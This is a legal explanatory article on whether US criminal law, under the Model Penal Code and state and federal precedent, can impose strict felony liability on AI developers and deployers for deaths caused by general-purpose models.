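# Criminal Strict Liability for Serious Injuries Caused by General-Purpose AI Models: The Model Penal Code's Limit and Its Reach

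## What strict liability means in criminal law, and why AI injuries raise the question

Strict liability in criminal law means liability without proof of fault. For an ordinary crime, prosecutors must prove that the defendant did what the law forbids and did it with a blameworthy state of mind. For a strict liability offence, they need not prove a state of mind for at least one part of it, so a person who took every reasonable care may still be guilty. The usual example is speeding, where a driver who exceeds the limit because her speedometer was wrong, through no fault of hers, is still guilty.

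The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, tried to confine strict liability in its Model Penal Code (MPC) of 1962, a model statute on which many states have drawn. The Code reserves strict liability for "violations", which are non-criminal offences that carry a fine and no prison term. Injuries involving AI models test that limit. When a model plays a part in a death, a prosecutor may be unable to prove that anyone had a blameworthy state of mind. A legislature could respond by no longer requiring that proof. The question is whether a US legislature may do so for deaths and serious injuries, so that companies that train or use the models can be convicted of a crime rather than a violation.

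### Developers, deployers and the dosing case

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many kinds of tasks and firms can build into many products. The developer trains the model and releases it. The deployer uses it in a product, a service or its own operations. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT on models it trained.

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, uses a finer division for generative AI. "Creators" build a model, "operators" build one and also host it for users, and "integrators" embed somebody else's model in their own service, as a bank might for its customer chatbot. An operator is therefore both a developer and a deployer, and an integrator is a deployer. Users are a separate group. Ordinary criminal law already covers a user who commits a crime with a chatbot's help, and that user is as guilty as one who had no such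 help.

In one hypothetical, the dosing case, a deployer builds a developer's model into a medication tool, the tool outputs a wrong dose, and a patient dies. The deployer's engineers and, very likely, a nurse or pharmacist who acted on the number came between the developer's work and the death.

### Act and fault

Most crimes require both forbidden conduct, called the actus reus, and a blameworthy state of mind, called the mens rea. Under the American Law Institute's 1962 *Model Penal Code* (official edition, 1985), the conduct must include a voluntary act or an omission. An omission alone counts only if the statute defining the crime expressly makes it sufficient or another law imposes a duty to act. Training a model, releasing it and switching on a medication tool are all acts. Leaving a faulty tool in service after complaints looks more like an omission, and a prosecutor relying on it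 alone would have to find a law requiring the company to withdraw the tool.

The common law described fault in looser terms, such as "maliciously" and "feloniously". According to England, in *Default Culpability Requirements*, these terms caused a good deal of trouble and generally applied to whole offences. The MPC replaced them with four defined terms and tied these to each material element, meaning each part of the offence (conduct, circumstance or result) that bears on the harm the law aims to prevent. A statute can therefore require knowledge for one element and only negligence for another. In the dosing case, the most important element is the result, the patient's death.

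A person causes a result purposely when causing it is his conscious object. An engineer who rigs the medication tool to state a lethal dose for a patient he wants dead acts purposely. A person causes a result knowingly when he is aware that it is practically certain to follow. Suppose a manager learns that the tool multiplies every opioid dose by ten and is aware that a patient is practically certain to die of it, but switches the tool on anyway because the contract calls for a launch that day. If a patient dies, she has killed knowingly, even though she wanted nobody dead.

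Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where the disregard is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. Here the product lead reads and understands test results showing that the model occasionally confuses milligrams with micrograms, but ships the tool without a check on units. Negligence involves the same kind of risk, but the defendant is unaware of it. The defendant should have perceived the risk, and the failure to do so is a gross deviation from reasonable care. A deployer may be negligent if its staff never test a single dose because none of them realize that such a fluent model could get a number wrong. Because the deviation must be gross, carelessness that would lose an ordinary civil suit may fall short of negligence under the Code. Proof of a more culpable mental state also satisfies a requirement for a less culpable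 one, so proof of purpose or knowledge satisfies a statute that requires only recklessness.

In another version of the case, the deployer tested the tool on many thousands of prescriptions and required a pharmacist to approve every dose, but one wrong figure got through because of a phrasing that nobody had foreseen. A prosecutor could not prove even negligence, so only a strict liability offence would apply to this deployer. H2O's *Strict Liability*, a page in an open online casebook, says that students often confuse negligence with strict liability, but an offence that requires proof of negligence is by definition not a strict liability offence.

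### Strict on every element, or only on the result

Here is a statute that a legislature might pass, the sample offence:

> "A developer or deployer whose general-purpose AI model causes death or serious bodily injury commits a felony of the third degree."

Felonies are the most serious class of crime in the MPC, and the third degree is the lowest of their three grades. The sample offence does not mention fault, so on a literal reading it is strict on every element. The prosecution would not have to prove that the company knew anyone was using the model for medicine, or that anyone at the company could have foreseen an injury.

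In *When is Strict Criminal Liability Just*, Simons (1997) calls this kind of liability "pure". Liability is "impure" when the prosecution must prove fault on at least one material element but not all. Felony murder in its harshest form imposes strict liability for a result, since a felon is liable for a death he neither intended nor foresaw. Statutory rape laws commonly impose strict liability as to a circumstance, the victim's age.

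The difference can be smaller than it looks. Simons imagines a legislature that proposes five years in prison for anyone who causes a forest fire. Law professors object that this is strict liability, so the legislature instead punishes anyone who knowingly carries a match in or near a forest and thereby causes a fire. The new version requires a mental state, but knowingly carrying a match is not blameworthy enough to justify the punishment. Simons concludes that the fault is formal and the liability is still strict in substance.

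A drafter could do the same to the sample offence by limiting it to companies that "knowingly release or use" a general-purpose model. Every developer knows that it is releasing its model, so the extra word would hardly make the offence harder to prove. The bill's sponsors could still truthfully say that it contained a mens rea requirement. Anyone checking an AI bill for strict liability therefore has to ask which element the fault word applies to, and especially whether it applies to the injury.

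### Criminal and civil strict liability

Strict liability also exists in civil law, where its purpose is compensation. A person hurt by a defective product can often recover damages from the manufacturer without showing that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer pays but is not convicted of a crime. In a criminal case, the state brings the charge, must prove each element beyond a reasonable doubt, and seeks a judgment that condemns the defendant as well as penalizing it. According to the explanatory notes to the MPC, its drafters could accept fines without fault for violations because the law ruled out "the condemnatory aspect of a criminal conviction".

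In the dosing case, a successful civil suit by the patient's family would end in a payment. A conviction under the sample offence would make the deployer a felon, and an individual defendant could go to prison. Civil and criminal proceedings can run at the same time. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 (Schneider 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*) and sued the company in June, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. Proposals for civil strict liability are separate from the offence considered here, even where the injury is the same.

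### What legal force the Model Penal Code has

The Model Penal Code (MPC) binds nobody until a state enacts a provision from it, and states chose which provisions to adopt. Robinson and Dubber (2007), in *The American Model Penal Code*, count fifty-two American criminal codes, one each for the fifty states, the District of Columbia and the federal government. Thirty-four states enacted new codes between 1962 and 1983 that drew on the MPC to some degree. Friedman (2024), in *Silent Revolution*, quotes a looser estimate of "forty or so" jurisdictions that based new codes on the MPC, none of which adopted it whole.

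A narrower count is more useful for liability without fault. England found twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show significant MPC influence. Seventeen of those acknowledge in their codes that a crime inside the code may carry absolute liability, the MPC's name for criminal strict liability. The MPC's drafters had meant to prevent this. So even a state that lawyers loosely call an "MPC state" may have left out the part of the MPC that would pose a problem for the sample offence. Florida is on the list of thirty-four but not the list of twenty-five. California, where OpenAI and several other large developers have their headquarters, prepared a draft code that never became law.

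Congress never adopted the MPC. A commission it set up in 1966 produced a comprehensive draft code in 1971, and a later bill based on that draft passed the Senate but not the House. Judges still consult the MPC as an authority. England (2023), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, found that more than 5,600 state cases and more than 2,600 federal cases had mentioned it by name as of April 2022. Even so, no statutory limit taken from the MPC would apply to a federal version of the sample offence, which would be limited only by the Constitution and the courts' own habits of interpretation.

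### Why fault is hard to prove after an AI injury

Developers cannot fully predict what their models will do. According to Just Security, a model may answer the same input differently on different occasions and may show capabilities that surprise the people who built it. This makes purpose or knowledge nearly impossible to prove in most accidents, but it is less of an obstacle to proving recklessness. A developer that has measured how often its model gets doses wrong is aware of a risk, even if it cannot say which patient will be harmed. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, and that taking it was a gross deviation from lawful conduct. The prosecutor could easily fail, because the product is useful and there is no settled standard for testing it.

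Knowledge of the risk is also spread among many people. In the dosing case, a tester at the developer may have seen the model confuse units without hearing of the medication tool, while the deployer's product team knew that patients depended on the tool but never saw the tests, so neither was aware of the whole risk. The Florida investigation gives some idea of how widely prosecutors may have to search for someone who was. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, the state asked for organisational charts of OpenAI's leadership on three dates over thirteen months, and for a list of all employees within ChatGPT with their titles or roles. Prosecutors who ask for that much have probably not yet decided whose mental state to examine.

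Other people may also act after the model has produced its output. The Florida case concerns a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people and injured six. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports the attorney general's accusation that ChatGPT acted as an accomplice by giving the suspect tactical advice on weapons, timing and location. OpenAI responded that the bot is "not responsible", according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026). Accomplice liability fits such facts poorly because it ordinarily requires an intention that the crime succeed, which a company offering the same general tool to everybody seldom has. Federal prosecutors have shown little interest in loosening that requirement. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division,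 said in a speech about digital assets that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime".

Just Security recounts two precedents from older technologies. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives knew of the design flaw and put savings first. The jury acquitted Ford. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and charged the backup driver, who had been streaming video. One acquittal and one charging decision are thin evidence for a general rule, and Just Security expects the risk for developers to grow as the dangers become better known. Still, the Pinto prosecution failed even though a known defect and a decision not to fix it are strong facts for a prosecutor.

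A strict liability offence would make the first two difficulties irrelevant, since the prosecution would not have to prove what anyone at the company foresaw or knew. What users and downstream firms did would still matter to causation.

### The questions a court would face

A prosecutor who brought the dosing case under the sample offence would run into these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Has the state enacted the MPC's limit on liability without fault, and if so, does a felony that the legislature creates later escape it?
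2. Did the legislature, by leaving fault out of the text, mean to dispense with it, or should the court read a fault requirement in?
3. If the legislature did mean to dispense with fault, does the Constitution permit a felony conviction and its punishment?
4. Do existing crimes that punish a death without proof of fault about the death lend the prosecution any support?
5. Did the model cause the patient's death, given everyone who acted between the output and the injection?
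6. Who is guilty of the offence: the developer, the deployer, both, or some of their officers as well?

The legislature would have to decide other questions, including whether an offence that still required some fault would cover the cases lawmakers care about, whether civil strict liability would work better, and whether it is right to convict a careful company because the injury was serious.

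## How the Model Penal Code limits liability without fault

The Model Penal Code first requires fault for every offence. Where a legislature has plainly dispensed with fault anyway, the Code no longer classes the offence as a crime and allows a fine but no prison sentence.

Section 2.02 of the MPC requires one of four kinds of fault for every material element of an offence. If a statute does not name the kind of fault, section 2.02(3) requires the prosecution to prove at least recklessness. Section 1.05(2) applies these rules to offences outside the criminal code, such as those in a public health law or a statute on AI. The sample offence contains no fault word, so under these sections alone, a prosecutor in the dosing case would have to prove that the deployer was reckless about the risk of death or serious injury. The careful deployer would not be guilty, because a prosecutor could not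 prove even negligence.

The only exception to section 2.02(1) is section 2.05. The American Law Institute's explanatory notes call it a "narrow allowance" for cases in which the sentence cannot exceed a fine.

### The exception in section 2.05

Section 2.05(1) lifts the fault requirement from two kinds of offence. The first is violations, though fault is still required if the definition of the offence includes it or if the court decides that requiring it is consistent with effective enforcement. The second is offences outside the criminal code, "insofar as" a legislative purpose to impose absolute liability "plainly appears". That purpose may be plain for one element of an offence and not for another. For instance, a court could decide that the legislature plainly meant deployers to be liable for deaths they could not have foreseen, but that deployers must still have been reckless about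 whether the model was general-purpose.

The drafters did not define "plainly appears". According to England, their commentary left its meaning to the courts and suggested that either a settled judicial interpretation or an explicit statement in the statute would be enough. The drafters were tempted to require an explicit statement but decided against it because courts had already read so many existing statutes as imposing strict liability.

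Under section 2.05(2)(a), when a statute outside the criminal code imposes absolute liability for any material element and a conviction rests on that liability, the offence is a violation, whatever penalty the statute itself sets. The commentary, as England quotes it, called the section a "frontal attack" on absolute liability and described the principle behind it as "too fundamental to be compromised". The legislature can still provide for conviction without fault, but it cannot imprison people on that basis, or call them criminals, unless it overrides the section.

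If the prosecution charges and proves "culpable commission" of the offence under section 2.05(2)(b), the offence is again a crime, with its original grade and ordinary sentence. Negligence is sufficient. In the dosing case, a deployer whose staff never tested any doses could be guilty of a third-degree felony, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, while a careful deployer would be guilty of a violation. The prosecutor does not have to choose between the two theories before trial, because section 1.07(4) lets a jury convict of a lesser offence that requires proof of fewer facts. If the jury rejects negligence, it can still find the deployer guilty of a violation.

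A felony conviction under the sample offence requires recklessness unless the purpose to dispense with fault plainly appears, in which case negligence is enough. A legislature that tries to impose strict liability but is limited by section 2.05 therefore still creates a felony that is easier to prove than if it had not addressed fault at all.

Section 2.05(1)(b) has no equivalent for offences inside the criminal code. The drafters assumed their own code would contain no strict liability crimes, but they made at least one exception. A reasonable mistake about age is no defence to a sexual offence that depends on the child being under ten.

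### What a violation costs

Section 1.04(5) defines a violation mainly by its penalty. An offence is a violation if the law calls it one, or if the only sentence available is a fine, forfeiture or other civil penalty. Because the definition does not refer to harm, a statute about a fatal overdose can create a violation, and a parking statute creates a crime if it authorizes a week in jail. The MPC therefore limits the sanction for strict liability, but it does not prevent a state from convicting a careful company of causing a death if the conviction leads to nothing worse than a fine or other civil penalty.

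Under section 6.02(4), the court may impose a fine for a violation or suspend the sentence, but it may not order prison or probation. (The MPC does allow imprisonment for contumacious non-payment, but that punishes the refusal to pay.) A violation is not a crime, and a conviction for one cannot bring any "disability or legal disadvantage based on conviction of a criminal offense". If a state bars companies with criminal convictions from public contracts, a deployer with only a violation on its record could still bid. But section 6.02(5) preserves any power other laws give the court to cancel a licence, order a forfeiture or impose another civil penalty. Losing a licence it needs to sell medication software could harm a company far more than the fine.

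Section 6.03 ordinarily caps the fine for a violation at $500, compared with $5,000 for a third-degree felony. These amounts date from 1962, and neither would be a significant expense for a large developer. But the section also permits a fine of double the defendant's gain from the offence, and any higher amount that a statute specifically authorizes.

Two procedural rules also affect the choice. Although a violation is "noncriminal," the prosecution must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt, as it must for a crime. Section 1.06(2) gives prosecutors six months to begin a case over a violation, compared with three years for a third-degree felony. Florida opened its criminal investigation of OpenAI about a year after the shooting at Florida State University, when the MPC's period for charging a violation would ordinarily have run out. A legislature that wanted to use violations for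 AI deaths would probably have to lengthen that period.

### The sample offence before and after the Code

Both parts of section 2.05(2) override existing law and apply "unless a subsequent statute otherwise provides". The result therefore depends on when the legislature passed the sample offence and on what else it wrote.

Suppose first that the sample offence already existed, outside the criminal code, when the state adopted the MPC. A court would look for a plain purpose to impose absolute liability. If it found none, the prosecution would have to prove recklessness. If it found one, perhaps because earlier decisions had settled the point, a conviction without fault would be a violation, and the grade "felony of the third degree" would apply only if the prosecution charged and proved at least negligence. The drafters had this situation mainly in mind, since state law was full of old regulatory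 offences with uncoordinated penalties.

AI offences will also rarely be in this situation. The states that drew on the MPC mostly enacted their codes decades before anyone sold a general-purpose AI model. Unless a state adopts a new criminal code, every AI offence will be created by a "subsequent statute".

Suppose a state with the MPC's text enacts the sample offence exactly as worded. The statute doesn't mention fault, and that omission alone should not make a legislative purpose to impose strict liability "plainly appear". On the most natural reading, the prosecution must prove recklessness, and the question of grade doesn't arise. A court might still find the purpose plain from other evidence, such as a committee report in which legislators complain about the difficulty of proving fault against AI companies. The court would then have to decide whether a no-fault conviction is a felony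 or a violation.

The state would argue that a later law making such a death a felony obviously "otherwise provides" than an earlier law making it a violation. The deployer could reply that, under the explanatory note, the statute must both come after the Code and make "contrary provision". Nearly every criminal statute states a grade or a penalty. If that were enough, section 2.05(2) would hardly ever reduce a later offence, and the drafters could have confined it to earlier ones. England supports the state's view, describing the downgrade as automatic unless the legislature enacted the offence after the Code. The deployer's reading fits the note better. It is also supported by section 1.02, under which courts are to resolve ambiguities in line with the Code's purposes, including "to safeguard conduct that is without fault from condemnation as criminal". Still, a judge who has just found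 that the legislature plainly meant to convict without fault may be reluctant to reduce what it called a felony to a violation punishable by a fine.

The word "felony" might preserve the offense's grade, but it also makes it harder for the state to show, at the earlier stage, that the legislature intended to impose strict liability. Courts often treat a heavy penalty as a sign that the legislature expected proof of fault.

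Finally, suppose that the legislature adds two sentences to the sample offence:

> "The prosecution need not prove any culpable mental state for this offense. Section 2.05(2) of the Penal Code does not reduce its grade."

The careful deployer is now guilty of a felony if the prosecution can prove the remaining elements, including causation under the MPC's separate rule for absolute liability in section 2.03(4). Both sentences are necessary for this result. Without the second, the offence plainly requires no fault, but its grade is again open to argument. Without the first, the grade is secure, but a court may still read recklessness into the offence. With both, the MPC's limit no longer applies, because a legislature can always depart from its own earlier statute. Only the Constitution could then prevent felony liability without fault.

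### Whether a very large fine is still only a fine

A legislature that preferred to stay within the limit could reclassify the sample offence as a violation and authorize a fine of, say, $50 million for each death. Section 6.03 allows "any higher amount specifically authorized by statute", and the offence would satisfy section 1.04(5) because the statute would authorize no prison term.

It is less certain that this fits the drafters' reasons. They tolerated strict liability for violations because a conviction for a violation carries no condemnation, which they thought came from the criminal verdict and the correctional sentence. On that view, the size of the fine is irrelevant, because a company that has paid $50 million for a violation still has no criminal conviction.

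But the drafters expected violations to be mainly regulatory offences and minor ones such as traffic offences, according to the explanatory notes, and their figure for the fine was $500. Anyone who reads that a company paid $50 million over a patient's death will probably assume the company did something wrong. The legal difference between a violation and a crime is also smaller for a company than for a person. A court cannot imprison a company, and under section 6.04(1) the sentence for any offence it commits is a fine or a suspended sentence. A $50 million fine for a violation would be ten thousand times the ordinary maximum for a third-degree felony. A crime would still differ in carrying the word "crime", the legal disadvantages that go with it, and the possibility that the court directs the prosecutor to seek the company's dissolution after a conviction. But dissolution requires a persistent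 course of purposeful criminal conduct, and a single unforeseen overdose does not meet that requirement.

How the legislature calculates the fine probably matters more than the amount. A fine of double the gain, which section 6.03(5) already permits, removes the profit from an activity and implies little about blame. A fine that rises with the number of deaths is harder to classify. The legislature may intend it to make the company pay for the harm its product causes, or to mark how terrible the event was. The second purpose is difficult to reconcile with a rationale that depends on the absence of condemnation, but the text of the MPC allows a legislature to pursue either.

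### Hawaii's version

Hawaii enacted both halves of section 2.05 in 1972, with some changes. The first half became section 702-212 of the state's penal code, *When state of mind requirements are inapplicable to violations* (Hawaii State Legislature, 1972). The official commentary calls strict liability "indefensible in principle" where a conviction can bring imprisonment and condemnation. It adds that regulatory statutes often appear to impose absolute liability when it is doubtful that the legislature intended this. Section 702-212(2) still accepts strict liability for a crime outside the penal code if the legislative purpose to impose it plainly appears.

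The Hawaii State Legislature's *Effect of absolute liability in reducing grade of offense to violation* (1972), section 702-213, contains the downgrade. It keeps the negligence route and the words "unless a subsequent statute otherwise provides". The commentary argues that negligence is sufficient because most penal statutes outside the code are regulatory. But the section adds an exception to the MPC's rule, so that a no-fault offence outside the code becomes a violation "except as provided in section 702-212(2)".

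Read literally, this exception means that the downgrade applies to almost no crimes. Section 702-212(2) covers crimes outside the code for which a purpose to impose absolute liability plainly appears, and these are the only crimes outside the code that can carry absolute liability. The commentary calls the exception "limited", but it is hard to see what the limit is. Elsewhere, the commentary states that section 702-213 makes such offences violations. England counts Hawaii among the states that permit strict liability for crimes outside their codes.

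For the sample offence, then, Hawaii's main protection is at the first step. If the legislature put the offence in a separate AI statute and wrote that no fault was necessary, it could probably make the offence a felony without mentioning the downgrade. If the statute did not mention fault, the prosecution would very likely have to prove recklessness. England reports that in *State v. Gonzalez* (2012), the Hawaii Supreme Court held that only express words or unequivocal legislative history can show a purpose to impose absolute liability. The court therefore required recklessness even for driving at an excessive speed, the usual example of strict liability.

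### New York, New Jersey, Illinois and Texas

These four states adopted default fault rules but also allow strict liability for offences in their criminal codes, and those offences remain crimes. The table gives the rules as England described them in 2020 and applies each to the sample offence as worded, assuming the court finds no legislative purpose to dispense with fault.

| State | Fault read into a silent offence | What displaces it | What the prosecution must prove about the patient's death |
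|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Negligence | Clear indication of legislative intent | The deployer should have perceived the risk, and its failure was a gross deviation from reasonable care |
| New Jersey | Knowledge | Clear indication of legislative intent | The deployer was aware that death was practically certain |
| Illinois | Intent, knowledge or recklessness, as the court chooses | Clear indication of legislative purpose | Depends on the court's choice |
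| Texas | Recklessness | A definition that "plainly dispenses with any mental element" | The deployer consciously disregarded the risk |

Under the same statute, a New York court could thus convict a grossly careless deployer while a New Jersey court acquitted a reckless one. In Illinois, the required mental state would be uncertain until an appeal court ruled. Courts there have required recklessness for hazing and knowledge for failing to file a tax return, and England notes that they sometimes choose the mental state without giving a reason.

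New York's rule is weaker than the table suggests. A court reads in a mental state where the forbidden conduct "necessarily involves" one, and it is unclear when conduct does. In *People v. Patterson* (2000), a New York City trial court treated failure to register as a sex offender as a strict liability offence, partly because it is easy to imagine someone failing to register without meaning to break the law. On that reasoning the sample offence would be strict too, since it is easy to imagine a company releasing a model without considering that it might kill someone. New Jersey uses nearly the same phrase, but its courts have deprived it of effect by treating knowledge as the mental state "necessarily involved" unless the legislature clearly indicates otherwise.

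### Where the default rules fail

England found that only four of the twenty-five MPC-influenced states have a default rule substantially similar to section 2.02(3): Arkansas, Delaware, Hawaii and Pennsylvania. Connecticut, Indiana and Maine have no default rule. The others weakened the rule in ways that a drafter of an AI offence could use.

The default rule is weaker in Texas, Utah, Arizona, Kansas and Missouri, where it applies only if the offence contains no fault requirement at all. One version of the sample offence covers only companies that "knowingly release or use" a model. Under section 2.02(4) of the MPC, a stated fault requirement applies to every material element unless a contrary purpose plainly appears. Adding "knowingly" could therefore make the offence much harder to prove, because the prosecution might have to show that the company knew someone was practically certain to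 be hurt. In Texas, the same word could instead prevent the default from applying and leave the death as a matter of strict liability. A Kansas appeal court reasoned similarly in the case of a woman whom a shop had banned. She said that she had been unable to read the form announcing the ban and had thought it was only a warning. The court held that the prosecution did not have to prove any fault about her lack of permission to enter, because the burglary statute already required an intent to commit a crime inside.

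Section 2.02(4) is not wholly reliable either. In *Stated Culpability Requirements*, England argues that it is unclear when the provision applies and that state courts have often exploited weaknesses in their own versions to justify strict liability.

A second weakness is that the default may not cover facts that only raise the grade of an offence. Seventeen states confine the default to the "definition" of an offence or the statute defining it, and courts in several of them have held that an aggravating fact needs no fault. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals did so in *Rodriguez v. State* (2018) for "serious bodily injury", an element of aggravated assault and one of the two results in the sample offence. A Texas drafter could create a minor offence of using a model in medicine without testing it, and make it a felony if someone suffers serious injury. The MPC's drafters meant their default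 to cover aggravating facts too, but they said so clearly only in the commentary, whose final version appeared after most of these states had enacted their codes.

Exceptions for legislative intent loosen the rule the most. A dozen states allow them even for offences inside their codes, and six more allow them for offences outside. Nearly all of these states require the intent to be clear or plain, but many courts accept less. In *State v. Rutley* (2007), the Oregon Supreme Court considered a law against selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school. The offence was a felony with a maximum sentence of twenty years, and the statute did not say whether the seller had to be at fault about the distance. The court held that no such fault was required. It took the severity of the grade as evidence that the legislature strongly wanted to protect children, and reasoned that requiring knowledge would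 reward dealers for not finding out where the schools were. England points out that the court never considered negligence, Oregon's actual default, which would have dealt with the wilfully ignorant dealer.

A prosecutor could similarly argue that requiring proof of knowledge would reward AI developers for not testing their models. As in *Rutley*, the answer is that requiring recklessness or negligence would remove most of that reward without convicting careful companies. The Oregon decision is also a poor guide to the sample offence because the drug dealer had chosen to do something that was already a serious crime, while releasing a general-purpose model is ordinarily lawful.

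Texas courts weigh six factors, including how severe the punishment is and how serious the harm to the public may be. For the sample offence, the felony grade would favour requiring fault, but the possible deaths would favour dispensing with it. The court would also consider how hard it is to prove a mental state, and an AI company's mental state is very hard to prove. Weighing these factors may produce sensible results, but a purpose that emerges only after a judge has weighed all six hardly appears "plainly".

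Scholars disagree about how much the wording of these provisions matters. Darryl Brown, a law professor who surveyed much the same states in 2012, concluded that differences between their codes explained little of what their courts decided. England finds instead that the states whose codes are closest to section 2.02(3) are far better at enforcing a fault requirement. The examples fit England's view. Hawaii required recklessness for speeding, while Oregon and New York, whose defaults are weaker, did not require fault for serious elements. But these examples are not a count of decisions, and the wording may not be the cause, since states that wanted to protect defendants may have both enacted stronger codes and appointed like-minded judges.

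As a remedy, England proposes that courts read recklessness into every element, including aggravating facts, unless the offence is a violation or the statute states explicitly that no fault is necessary. The sample offence as worded would then require recklessness for every element. The proposal also gives up the MPC's downgrade. England reasons that legislatures have been so willing to impose strict liability for serious crimes that a code should at least make them say so openly. A state with such a rule could still convict the careful deployer of a felony if its statute included one sentence saying that no fault is necessary.

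## How courts read a criminal statute that is silent about fault

When a criminal statute does not mention fault, a federal court presumes that Congress wanted the prosecution to prove mens rea unless the statute's text, history or subject indicates otherwise. Federal courts use this presumption in place of a default rule like section 2.02(3) of the MPC. Because the presumption is about what Congress intended, a clear enough statute overrides it. It binds only courts reading federal statutes, although many state courts reason the same way about their own states' statutes.

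The main exception is for public welfare offences, which are regulatory offences that typically concern food, drugs or dangerous goods. Courts have often read silence in these statutes to mean that the prosecution need not prove full mens rea. The Supreme Court has never defined the category precisely, so lawyers would have to compare the sample offence with decided cases to argue whether it belongs.

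### Narcotics and scrap metal

The most helpful case for a prosecutor is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Balint* (1922). The government charged the defendants with selling derivatives of opium and coca leaves without the official order form that the Narcotic Act of 1914 required. The indictment did not allege that they knew what they were selling, so the trial court quashed it. The Supreme Court reversed in a very short opinion, after the defendants did not appear. The offence carried up to five years in prison, the same maximum as a third-degree felony under the MPC.

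Chief Justice Taft concluded that Congress wanted anyone who dealt in drugs to find out "at his peril" whether the statute covered them. He thought Congress had weighed the injustice of punishing an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers and had chosen to protect the buyers. It probably also mattered to Congress that sellers could find out what they were selling and that prosecutors would struggle to prove what sellers knew.

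Thirty years later, in *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court limited *Balint*. Morissette, a scrap collector, took three tons of spent bomb casings that had been rusting in heaps on an Air Force practice range in Michigan and sold them for $84. Prosecutors charged him under a statute that punished anyone who steals or "knowingly converts" government property. He said he had thought the casings were abandoned, but the trial judge refused to let the jury consider this and sentenced him to two months in prison or a $200 fine. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

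Justice Jackson wrote that if *Balint* were a general rule, it would remove mens rea from every federal crime whose text did not expressly keep it. He traced the public welfare offence to the industrial revolution. Powerful machines, fast traffic, crowded cities and the mass distribution of food and drugs had created new dangers, and legislatures responded with new duties of care. Breaches of these duties often create only a risk of injury. The person responsible can usually prevent them with reasonable care, the penalties are usually small, and a conviction does little damage to a reputation. Stealing, by contrast, is one of the oldest crimes. Courts had always required intent for it, and Congress presumably meant to keep that requirement when it wrote a theft statute without mentioning intent.

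Jackson also rejected Taft's suggestion that courts could dispense with knowledge where proving it would obstruct the statute's purpose, an argument prosecutors would make about AI. Jackson replied that this is circular, because requiring proof of intent obstructs a statute's purpose only if the purpose was to convict people without that proof. The difficulty of proving fault against an AI company does not show that the legislature wanted to allow convictions without fault.

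### Price checks and a converted rifle

In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not create strict liability crimes. Prosecutors had charged gypsum board manufacturers and their officials with price fixing because they telephoned competitors to check what price a rival was offering a particular customer. An individual faced up to three years in prison or a fine of up to $100,000. The trial judge told the jury that the law presumed an intent to fix prices if the calls had affected prices. The Supreme Court held that intent was an element of the offence, which the jury had to decide from the evidence. It was concerned that firms would avoid lawful and useful conduct if they could be convicted for mistakenly coming close to what the law prohibits. If the calls did affect prices, the defendants' knowledge that this was probable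 was enough to prove intent.

Of the leading cases, *Gypsum* is the closest in structure to the sample offence, because liability depended on a result. The others mostly concern facts that already existed when the defendant acted, such as what was in a bottle.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Staples v. United States* (1994) is the fullest modern treatment of criminal statutes that are silent about fault. Police found an AR-15 rifle in Harold Staples's home. An AR-15 normally fires one shot per trigger pull, but someone had filed away a metal stop on this one and fitted it with military parts so that it could fire automatically. That made it a machine gun, which federal law required him to register. Staples testified that it had never fired automatically in his possession and that he did not know it could. The trial judge told the jury that knowing he had a dangerous device of a kind likely to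 be regulated was enough for guilt. The jury convicted him, and he received five years' probation and a $5,000 fine, though the maximum was ten years in prison.

The government relied on *United States v. Freed* (1971), which had allowed a prosecution for possessing unregistered hand grenades without proof that the defendant knew they were unregistered. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority in *Staples*, answered that Freed had at least known he had grenades, and a person would hardly be surprised to learn that possessing them is not innocent. Guns in general were different because Americans have a long tradition of owning them lawfully, and about half of American homes contained one. Regulation did not change this. Cars are also dangerous and heavily regulated, but Thomas thought the Court would hesitate to read a silent statute as allowing prison for a driver who did not know his car's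 emissions had risen above the limit. The prosecution therefore had to prove that Staples knew about the features that made his rifle a machine gun. The ten-year maximum sentence supported that reading.

Thomas added in a footnote that even public welfare offences are not usually strict on every element, since the defendant must at least know that he is dealing with something dangerous. Someone who ships acid believing it is distilled water would not be guilty of shipping acid without the right papers. This requirement would do little to protect an AI company if courts classed general-purpose models as dangerous goods, because every developer knows that it is releasing a model.

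### How far the word "knowingly" extends

In two later cases, the statute did contain a fault word, and the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide which elements it covered. The statute in *United States v. X-Citement Video, Inc.* (1994) set a maximum sentence of ten years for anyone who "knowingly" ships or distributes a film if making it involved a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The owner of a video business had sold tapes of a performer who was under eighteen when she made some of them. On the most natural grammatical reading, "knowingly" applied only to the shipping and distributing, so a courier who knew only that a box contained film would be guilty if the film turned out to show a minor in such conduct.

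The Court held that "knowingly" also covered the performer's age and the sexual content. It reasoned that the presumption applies to each element that makes otherwise innocent conduct criminal, and that the performer's age was such an element because films of adults are lawful. The dissent objected that the Court had rewritten the sentence. *Level of Scienter Required for Child Pornography Distributors* (Egan, 1996) examines that objection in a critique of the decision.

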